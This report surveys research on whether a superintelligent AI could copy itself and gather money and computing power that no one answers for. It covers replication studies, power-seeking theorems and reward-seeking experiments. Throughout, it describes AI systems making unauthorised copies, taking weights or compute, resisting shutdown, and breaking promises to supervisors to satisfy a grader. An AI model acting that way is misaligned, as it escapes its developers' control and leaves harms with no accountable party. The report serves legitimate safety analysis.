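# Could a Superintelligent AI Copy Itself and Gain Resources That No One Answers For?

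## What is assumed and what is asked

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. One old worry is that such a system might set up more running copies of itself, and that these might gain money and computing power without any person or institution answering for what the copies do. This report asks whether that could happen if a superintelligence existed, without predicting that one will.

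The condition is only that the AI is very good at intellectual work, not that it has a goal, an internet connection, a bank account or a single computer chip. A very able system on a machine that nobody connects to anything may never copy itself or gain resources. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly its ability would lead to a goal, connections and resources.

A further question is whether the answer depends on people solving alignment first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI's propensity to act as people intend, or in keeping with their values or norms. The people in question may be its developers, its users or society as a whole. For copying, the developer's intentions usually matter most, because the developer holds the system's files and decides where it may run.

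### Models, weights and agent software

The leading AI systems run on models, which are large networks of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of each connection to improve the network's outputs. These strengths are called the model's weights, and after training they are stored in a file as a long list of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs, usually text. To act, it needs a second program, called agent software or scaffolding. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The program sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action. The program carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to a running record and sends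 the record back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or gets stuck.

A full copy of an agent therefore includes the weights, the agent software, and whatever the agent has saved, such as notes and passwords. All of this is data, which computers can copy exactly. A human brain also stores much of what it has learned in the strength of connections between cells, but nobody can copy those from one brain to another. As Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a model cannot normally read its own weights. But an agent with access to the right file system doesn't need to, because it can copy the file that holds them and start a new instance.

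Starting the new instance is the hard part. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) count an AI as self-replicating only if it produces, with no human help, a separate running copy with the same functions as the original. For that reason they mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can reach a model such as OpenAI's o1 only through the company's servers. An agent using such a model could copy its agent software to a new machine, but the copy would not be independent, because it and the original would both send every request to the same company and would both stop if the company switched the server off.

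Software needs chips, electricity and a network that others provide, so one could object that it never really replicates itself. Hintze answers that nothing does by that standard, since viruses need a host's cells and humans need amino acids that their bodies cannot make. That seems right about the meaning of "self-replication", but the dependence still matters in practice, because whoever supplies the chips and electricity can also withhold them.

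This report assumes that a superintelligence would be a trained model stored in a file, like today's systems. Copying would be much harder if its learned state were stored in hardware that nobody could read out, but current practice gives little reason to expect such a design.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. He presented a design in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 and in a book that Arthur Burks completed in 1966. The machine carries a description of itself. One part reads the description to build the offspring, and another part copies the description into it. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the firm BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself instead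 of just moving. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer) that disrupted machines across the early internet. Nobody could usefully have said who owned the copies, but Morris could still be tried for releasing the worm, and his was the first felony conviction under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

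Worms like these used computers without permission, but they did not earn money, rent servers or change plans when something went wrong. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation group METR, named the broader set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI has these abilities to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its weights and agent software on new systems and improve them, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

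### The links that must all hold

The full worry needs a somewhat longer chain than that definition.

1. The system wants copies and resources, or someone has set it to get them.
2. It can make working copies.
3. It can keep them running, including when people try to remove them.
4. It can pay for what the copies need, or seize it.
5. It can turn the copies and the resources into power over what happens in the world.

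METR's four abilities cover the middle of the chain, and METR deliberately left out motive. When a test agent refused an unethical step, the human overseers rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue, because they wanted to measure the agents' abilities rather than their inclinations. Kinniment and colleagues also did not require an AI to be able to take its own weights from its developer, since the weights might leak or a human thief might steal them. The second link can therefore hold without any cleverness on the AI's part.

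For the first link, the standard argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A person can also supply the motive. Someone might build or instruct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, as Bengio and colleagues note, or because they believe less human control would be good. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, suggest that developers might launch an agent that funds and copies itself in the hope of profit or as an open-ended experiment. Such an agent may be doing exactly what its developer intended, so solving alignment, in the sense of making an AI follow its developer's intentions, would not break this link.

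The third link can also hold without the fourth. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that earns more than it spends but runs with a single hosting provider, so shutting down that instance disables the agent however much money it has. The first four links can also hold without the fifth. For example, a thousand copies that earn just enough to cover their own server bills would be a nuisance and might raise tax issues.

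If, purely for illustration, each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Multiplying probabilities this way is the usual method of making a long argument look weak, and a known mistake is to pick each figure as if the earlier links were still in doubt, which makes the result too low. An AI that has made copies against resistance has already shown much of the skill it needs to keep them running, and the premise of superintelligence raises the odds of every link that depends on ability. It raises the odds of the first link much less, because ability does not by itself determine what a system is after.

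Bengio and colleagues treat an AI's "deployment environment", meaning what it can reach and what it has permission to do, as separate from its capability and propensity. An AI whose work gives it access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

### Authorised and unauthorised copies

Copying a model is routine. A company that sells access to a model may run thousands of instances of it at once, and it can count them, bill for them and turn them off. A copy is unauthorised when the people with the right to decide where the model runs have not agreed to it.

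The distinction between the two is not the same as the distinction between safe and dangerous. A company could authorise so many copies of its own system, with such broad permissions, that the last step would hold even if the model's weights never left the company's computers.

It is also sometimes hard to say whether a copy was authorised. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen in which AI agents create further agents that no human asked for. The owner allowed the first agent to run but may never have considered that it could create others. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, then renting a server and starting a copy there may not breach a licence, even though no person decided to make the copy.

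### What makes resources unaccountable

An AI might buy computing time for a retailer, using the retailer's account. Even if it buys badly, or buys thousands of hours that nobody wanted, the bill still goes to the retailer. The bank can freeze the account, the tax office knows whom to contact, and anyone who is harmed has someone to sue.

Suppose a program keeps its money in a cryptographic wallet, sells a service and pays its own server costs. Qu and colleagues explain that control of such a wallet depends on holding its secret keys, not on a verified identity. The program's owner then dies, and nobody else has the keys. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same example, in which the program does some harm years later and nobody can find a responsible person. The program's money and computing power are then unaccountable resources,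 a term that covers money, computing power, labour or legal rights under an AI's control for whose use no identifiable person or body answers.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them out and collects payments, and that keeps running after the record of its owner is lost. Other systems may be left without an owner deliberately, and Fagan expects tax avoidance to be one reason. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) adds cases in which owners lose their keys or the members of an online organisation drift away. Much of the paper is design fiction about an invented technical standard dated 2035, so it is weak evidence about what will happen. But it starts from a real project, Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 and runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and produce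 successor agents.

A wallet lets a program pay without a human approving each purchase, which is less than its promoters sometimes claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, describes this as automation rather than independence, because operators can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. This is correct for most agents, but whether a program has an owner is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it. A hosting company can be able to shut down a program that has no owner, even if it doesn't know the program exists, and a known owner can be unable to stop a program. The worry about superintelligence is greatest when a program has no owner and no one can shut it down.

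### Whether one can start from "it exists"

Some people reject the premise because it assumes a superintelligent AI without saying where it came from. They argue that the system's origin settles most of what the question asks, including what goals it has, what hardware it runs on and who is watching it. If the origin is left unspecified, each reader can imagine the most frightening one or the most soothing one.

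A partial reply to this objection is that a system far above human level may behave so differently from any weaker system, especially if it has replaced itself with a redesigned successor along the way, that people could not predict its behaviour even from a full account of its origin. Reasoning from the origin therefore requires care, but the origin is still relevant. A more radical form of the objection holds that superhuman work would come from a crowd of specialised services and that no single agent would ever exist, in which case the question "Could it copy itself?" would have no clear subject.

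The sensible response is to name some origins and see whether the answer changes between them. At least three differ enough to matter.

The system might be a closed laboratory model, whose weights sit on the developer's machines and which outsiders can reach only through an interface. The developer has trained its goals, however imperfectly, and can log what it does. To make an unauthorised copy, the system would have to get its weights out or run the copy unnoticed on the developer's own hardware. The developer has a great deal of hardware; Bengio and colleagues say the first stage of training alone takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They also note that the public and policymakers know little about systems that companies use only internally. In practice, the company would do most of the monitoring.

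Releasing an open-weight model puts the second link partly in place. The developer cannot recall the weights, users can strip out safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and no one monitors much of the use. Whoever retrains a copy can change its goals, so different copies may have different goals. Hardware limits how far the copies can spread. Hintze thinks current large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect, but that better chips and algorithms may change this. Everyone else, including the people trying to stop the copies, would also have the same model.

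Or other AIs might have built the superintelligent AI. Its goals would then depend on what goals those AIs tried to give it and how well they succeeded. They would face their own problem of successor alignment, which is making sure that a copy or an improved version serves the goals of the AI that made it. If they built it inside a company, the company would still own the machines and could go back through the records. But Kinniment and colleagues list training more advanced successors among the things that a population of escaped copies might do with its money, and a system built that way would have had no human developer and no owner from its first day.

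## Why an AI would seek copies and resources

A superintelligence might get different goals from a closed laboratory, a user who retrains open weights, or a population of other AIs. The standard argument for expecting it to seek copies and resources does not depend on which goals it gets.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He expected sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this list into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). If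 that is right, we cannot assume that a superintelligence would be too wise to want something harmful or silly.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The system has some final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the goal and has more resources.
3. A superintelligence would notice this.
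4. So a superintelligence will probably try to keep running, keep its goal and gain resources, whatever the goal is.

A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither achieves anything further once someone switches it off. Omohundro called the tendencies to seek resources and avoid shutdown "drives" because he expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to counteract them.

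An AI might copy itself to insure against being lost and to get more work done. Suppose each machine has a 10% chance per year of failing or being turned off. A system running on one machine then has a 10% chance of disappearing within the year. If it has instances on three machines and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. The losses are not independent if all three instances are in one company's data centre, because a single decision can end them all. An AI that wants insurance therefore has more reason to put copies on machines that different people control, and those are the copies a developer is least likely to have authorised.

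An AI might also want copies for their labour. A person who wants more work done has to find and train someone, whereas a model can start another instance that already has all its skills. Each instance needs chips, so an AI that wants more labour will soon want more computing power. Both motives assume that the copy will pursue the same goal as the original, which is false if the goal refers to the agent itself ("that I succeed").

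Premise 1 does not cover systems without goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says it is not obvious that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent with goals. But Tarsney expects people to build such agents on purpose, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace a lot of paid labour.

### Counting reward functions

Premise 2 is about "most" goals, so it needs a way to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent's situation. The model has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal.

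In a small example of the same kind, an agent starts at a fork. One action switches it off for good. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can move to A, B or C and stay there.

```
start ──┬── off
        │
        └── junction ──┬── A
                       ├── B
                       └── C
```

If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, only its final state matters. Four different reward values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In six of them "Off" gets the highest value, so the agent does best by switching itself off. In the other eighteen the best state is A, B or C, so three quarters of the reward functions favour staying on. If the junction led to a thousand final states instead of three, the share would be 1,000 in 1,001.

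Turner and colleagues count in the same way. They take a reward function, reassign its values among the states in all possible ways, and count how many of the resulting versions make each action optimal. Their general result is weaker than the count in this example. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and can remain in some state other than shutdown, the versions that make shutdown optimal never outnumber those that make avoiding it optimal, whatever the starting values.

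They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a given state, they take the reward it could get from there by acting optimally and average that over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Then being off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three.

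The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Let γ (gamma) be the weight it puts on each later step relative to the one before, from 0 for an agent that cares only about the next state to nearly 1 for a very patient one. With the same random rewards, and after rescaling both sides, the agent stays on if

R(off) < (1 − γ) · R(junction) + γ · max[R(A), R(B), R(C)].

The right-hand side lies between 0 and 1, and a random number between 0 and 1 falls below it with probability equal to its value. The share of reward functions that favour staying on is therefore its average, (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. A completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0) is as likely to switch itself off as to stay on, and the share rises towards three quarters as γ approaches 1.

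If a backup copy can still reach A, B and C, switching off the original no longer rules them out. So an agent has a reason to make a copy early if the copy would serve its goal equally well. Once the copy exists, the agent has less reason to resist the shutdown of any one instance.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes optimal agents that know exactly how their environment works, can always tell which state they are in, and never make a mistake. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to hold for these systems too, but leave the proof to later work. A superintelligent AI would be far better than people at planning, so it would be closer to the theorem's agents than any system of 2026 is.

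It does not address how likely different goals are. The count gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, but Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. If A, B and C are merged into one state, "still working", the share of reassignments that favours staying on drops from three quarters to a half.

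Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem is about where an agent tends to end up, not about every step on the way. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also had no formal account of when an agent's search for power takes power away from others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

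Three quarters of the reward functions also favour not ending up in A, so the arithmetic isn't special to survival. Shutdown differs because it is the only outcome on its side of the fork. An agent that chooses it gives up three alternatives at once, whereas an agent that goes to the junction has given up only one.

### Whether more power is always more useful

Tarsney removes some of these assumptions by working with decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and then reaches an outcome. The agent still maximises expected utility, but its utilities can be anything. The only conditions are that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

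In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. In the simplest case, one option offers every lottery that the alternative does, plus some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power.

Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had that same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. The small graph would match this case if the agent could also switch itself off from the junction. Three quarters of random agents would then strictly prefer the junction, and the other quarter would be indifferent. If the indifferent ones tossed a coin, seven eighths of all agents would go to the junction.

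A stronger case is one where the more powerful option lets the agent do at least slightly better at any goal. Almost every random agent takes that option, even at a small risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power are roughly like this, though only with a good deal of idealisation.

But real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. An agent that spends a week setting up copies has a week less for its task. When each option offers something the other lacks, counting the possibilities each leaves open may not help predict which one an agent will choose. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Outcome 3 has the same chance in every case, so the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers outcome 1 or outcome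 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 go up and those that prefer outcome 2 go down, so random agents split evenly, even though only going down leaves a further choice.

Tarsney proves more generally that no notion of power can both rank all of an agent's options and be useful for most goals. Prediction is easier when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost anything would do well on almost any goal. The theory is therefore strongest for a system that could take control of everything and weakest for small early steps such as renting a second server, which an agent might or might not take depending on its goal.

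Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow also starts from randomly chosen desires and asks whether they support Bostrom's later claim that the default outcome of building a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. Gallow doesn't think power-seeking is among the convergent goals. Power can be defined as something useful, for instance as the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, but Gallow objects that this makes the claim that power-seeking is convergent easy to establish and uninteresting.

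That is a fair criticism of the broad claim about power. It weakens the case for copying less, because a backup leaves less to chance and keeps later choices open, and these are two of the three biases that Gallow accepts. But if someone discovers an unauthorised copy, they could supervise the original more closely or retrain it, so making a copy may leave more to chance overall.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler question even the drive to keep one's goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has the goal. A natural reply is that the agent decides beforehand, while it still has the goal and can foresee that dropping it would make success less likely. If they are right, the argument loses one of its three means, but the other two, survival and resources, matter most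 for copying.

Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, the account also needs a baseline for comparison. A thousand dollars may help an agent compared with having nothing, but not compared with what it could have done in the time it took to earn the money.

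### Trained systems are not random draws

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence and observed what they pursued in unfamiliar environments. Across more than 100 training sequences and over 250 new environments, they found that salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised. The agents' goals depended on their training but weren't always the goals it was meant to teach.

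The best objection to treating the three-quarters figure, or any figure like it, as a probability is that a developer who trains a system to accept shutdown doesn't pick from the 24 reward functions at random. The developer aims for the six that rank "off" highest.

It is less damaging to the informal argument, which needs only that resources help with the goals a system might really end up with. They would help with many of the goals that companies would deliberately give an AI, such as making money or curing a disease, but they help less with bounded goals. An AI that only wants to finish this report by noon, using this computer, has little use for a second data centre. It might still want extra computers to be more certain of finishing, but the gain is small, and a modest dislike of breaking rules would outweigh it.

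Training might also make an AI want resources for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe is a good way to get it. For example, a firm that wants a profitable research assistant might reward it for securing grants and cloud credits along the way. The assistant could then learn to collect cloud credits even when the research no longer needs them, without reasoning that they would help it achieve some other goal.

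### Wanting resources and taking them

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that discussions of AI often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that power would make an agent's goals more likely to come about. Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents will in fact pursue power. The first can be true without the second, because agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Most people could better achieve their goals with their neighbour's savings, for example, but most don't take them. An argument that power-seeking AI would lead to catastrophe has to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

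None of the theorems closes the gap between the two claims. Suppose an AI tries to take some computing power without permission and succeeds with probability p. It gains G if it succeeds and loses L if people catch it and respond. Suppose it also subtracts H for the harm or rule-breaking itself. The attempt is then worthwhile for the AI only if pG − (1 − p)L − H is above zero. Instrumental convergence is an argument that G is positive for most goals, but it doesn't establish anything about H.

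Superintelligence would raise p, the chance of getting away with theft, perhaps to nearly one, and so remove much of the deterrence that keeps selfish people honest. An AI with no objection to theft would then steal whenever the gain was worth the trouble, but one with a firm objection would not steal even if it was sure of getting away with it. Any argument about an AI's motives therefore has to address alignment, whether with the developers' intentions or with humanity's.

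A capable AI would also have lawful ways to get what it wants. If it can earn money faster than any person, buying computing time may be easier than stealing it, especially when theft would provoke a fight. So even a superintelligence with a fairly strong respect for property could accumulate a great deal. Knowing that it would not steal is much less reassuring than knowing that it would not acquire resources, because resources that no one answers for may be acquired lawfully as well as by theft.

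### What reinforcement learning adds

The theoretical arguments are about what an agent with a given goal would want. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The goal the model learns might be the one the developer intended, or it might be to get a high score. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of the company's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers, for example, single quotation marks in computer code while the leadership prefers double ones. The other copy learned the reverse.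 Both then did the same coding tasks. If each copy uses the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed comparatively little over the run. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

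In a higher-stakes test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they had taught it the opposite. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

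The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

Some theory also suggests when to expect reward-seeking. A trick that works in one training environment earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader will score highly earns reward in every environment. If 1,000 training attempts cover 10 environments, each local trick gets about 100 chances to be reinforced. If they cover 500 environments, it gets two, while a general strategy still gets all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge,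 even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It similarly predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments.

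Whether a model that wants a high score would also seek copies and servers depends on why it wants the score. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their test cannot distinguish between the two. A model that only wants good marks on its current task has little use for a copy on a machine where nobody is grading. A model with another objective might behave well only as long as graders have power over it, and would find a copy beyond their reach very useful.

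Even a model that wants to score well might eventually try to seize control of the grading process. It would then want to survive and gain resources so that people couldn't take that control back. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes several ways a model's wish to score well could lead to human disempowerment, but calls its analysis inherently speculative.

Reinforcement learning need not produce bad motives. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI reported training a model partly on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They found evidence that such training can make models beneficial more broadly. If graders reliably rewarded models for staying within their permissions, a general habit of doing so could spread through varied training for the same reason that reward-seeking does.

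### Why long tasks may matter

An agent with ten minutes to fix a bug gains nothing by looking for more computers. Suppose instead that its task takes H hours on one machine and divides evenly between two, and that getting a second machine takes s hours during which no other work gets done. It then finishes in s + H/2 hours, so getting the second machine saves time whenever s is less than H/2. If s is five hours, getting the machine adds an hour to an eight-hour task but saves 45 hours on a 100-hour one.

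Training that rewards fast or thorough results on longer tasks would therefore also reward getting more machines or more time, for example by delaying a deadline or a shutdown, unless the environment made this impossible or the grader penalised it. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, one participant argues that training should favour covert power-seeking only if it brings a benefit within the length of a training task, which is currently short. Another worries that a model could accidentally pick up long-term desires even from training that seems to reward only short-term ones.

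Longer tasks are commercially attractive, so the time limit is likely to loosen. What the agent learns from these tasks would depend a good deal on how it is allowed to get the second machine. Training rewards asking if the agent has to ask and the grader marks it down for going around a refusal. But if the grader looks only at the finished work, an agent that takes the machine without permission gets the same score as one that rents it openly.

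## Whether people must have solved alignment first

To get a second machine, an agent has to find one, gain access to it and set it to work. This takes skill, but the agent doesn't need to share its developer's goals. So a superintelligence could copy itself and gain resources before people had solved alignment, unless one of two claims that some people defend is true: that very high intelligence always brings good goals, or that nobody would build and use a superintelligence that wasn't already aligned.

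*Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024) quotes a definition from the researcher Paul Christiano that suits this question: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The operator may be the developer, an employee or a customer, and may want something that is bad for everyone else.

### Intelligence and goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI at any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal, so high intelligence does not always bring good goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on an island.

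The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes other exceptions that depend on an AI's surroundings. An AI might have a reason to change its goal if other agents would treat it better with a different one.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for often treating "a superintelligence could have harmful goals" as if it meant "it almost certainly will". The criticism is fair, and it matters a good deal for how much to worry. It matters less for whether a misaligned superintelligence could copy itself, because that requires only that such a system can exist.

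One objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and other facts that nobody can observe in nature, so it could work out moral facts too. Häggström points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the objection also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral facts, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. The view that moral judgement inherently motivates is called internalism.

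Realism and internalism are both respectable positions, though fewer philosophers hold both than hold either one. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share lower.

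Dung also argues that internalism would be little comfort even if it were true. A strict internalist would accept that a superintelligence could declare killing wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and would deny only that the declaration was a sincere moral judgement.

Even a superintelligence that acted morally might make copies of itself that nobody had authorised. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether people would accept the right course of action if it meant letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards. In a less extreme case, an AI might conclude that it ought to run a million copies of itself to cure diseases, whatever its developer thought.

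Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They find the orthogonality thesis plausible if intelligence means the ability to reach given goals. But the superintelligence that people fear is supposed to be like a human mind, only better, and humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an AI a motive to change it.

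Dung's reply works for an AI with one fixed goal, but a trained system may have several conflicting goals, and reflection could well change how such a system acts. Copying doesn't depend on who is right, because renting a server and installing software on it requires only the ability to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon doubt that this ability could grow into a danger to humanity, since a superhuman chess program is limited to chess. But an agent that administers servers already works in the domain where copying happens.

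### How goals are learned

Other critics accept that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible but doubt that any realistic process would produce them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both serve survival and growth, so it is unrealistic to separate them completely. Training differs from evolution, so the parallel may not hold. If it does, an AI's intelligence would come with a drive to survive and grow, which would make the AI more likely to copy itself.

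*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that training, self-modification and competition would favour systems that value intelligence and keeping their options open. It explicitly does not claim that such systems would be good for people. These systems would also have many uses for extra computers.

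Dung points to reinforcement learning as evidence on the other side. Developers can train a system to do very well on nearly any reward function, even one that poorly captures what they wanted. Video game agents have learned to go in circles picking up points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could also train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with any reward they liked.

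The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that broad training makes such failures less likely. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a mistake. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

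This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean by a goal, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a misaligned one would also know the right answer.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AIs would seek power to the point of catastrophe, but much milder misalignment could lead to unauthorised copying. For example, an AI that cares slightly too much about finishing its work and slightly too little about permission might start a copy of itself on a server it wasn't supposed to use, even if it never harmed anyone on purpose.

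### Useful, therefore aligned

A more practical reason to think alignment must come first is that nobody wants an AI that ignores instructions. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If developers couldn't get the robots' objectives right, the likely result would be few profitable robots, rather than many that kill people's cats. Failures are also expensive. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

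The history of language models gives this some support. An "alignment tax" is the usefulness that a system loses when developers make it safer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 was both better aligned and far more useful than its base model, the version not yet trained to be helpful. If that pattern continued, a superintelligence in wide use would already be aligned to some degree, and its existence would be evidence of progress on alignment.

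That much seems right, but "to some degree" covers a wide range. A developer could do well at making an AI follow instructions, which customers notice every day, while neglecting whether it leaves a spare server alone when nobody is watching, which they don't. A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* adds that even if work on alignment makes AI more useful on average, a safe transformative AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

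Barnett distinguishes between an AI that does what its operator wants because it shares the operator's values and one that does so because cooperating currently gets it something. The two look the same as long as cooperating is the better option. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than people, that design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. They would be enormously useful, and many people would want to give them more to do, although they would have no particular wish to help humanity. A superintelligence might break such a bargain and get away with it, as it might with theft.

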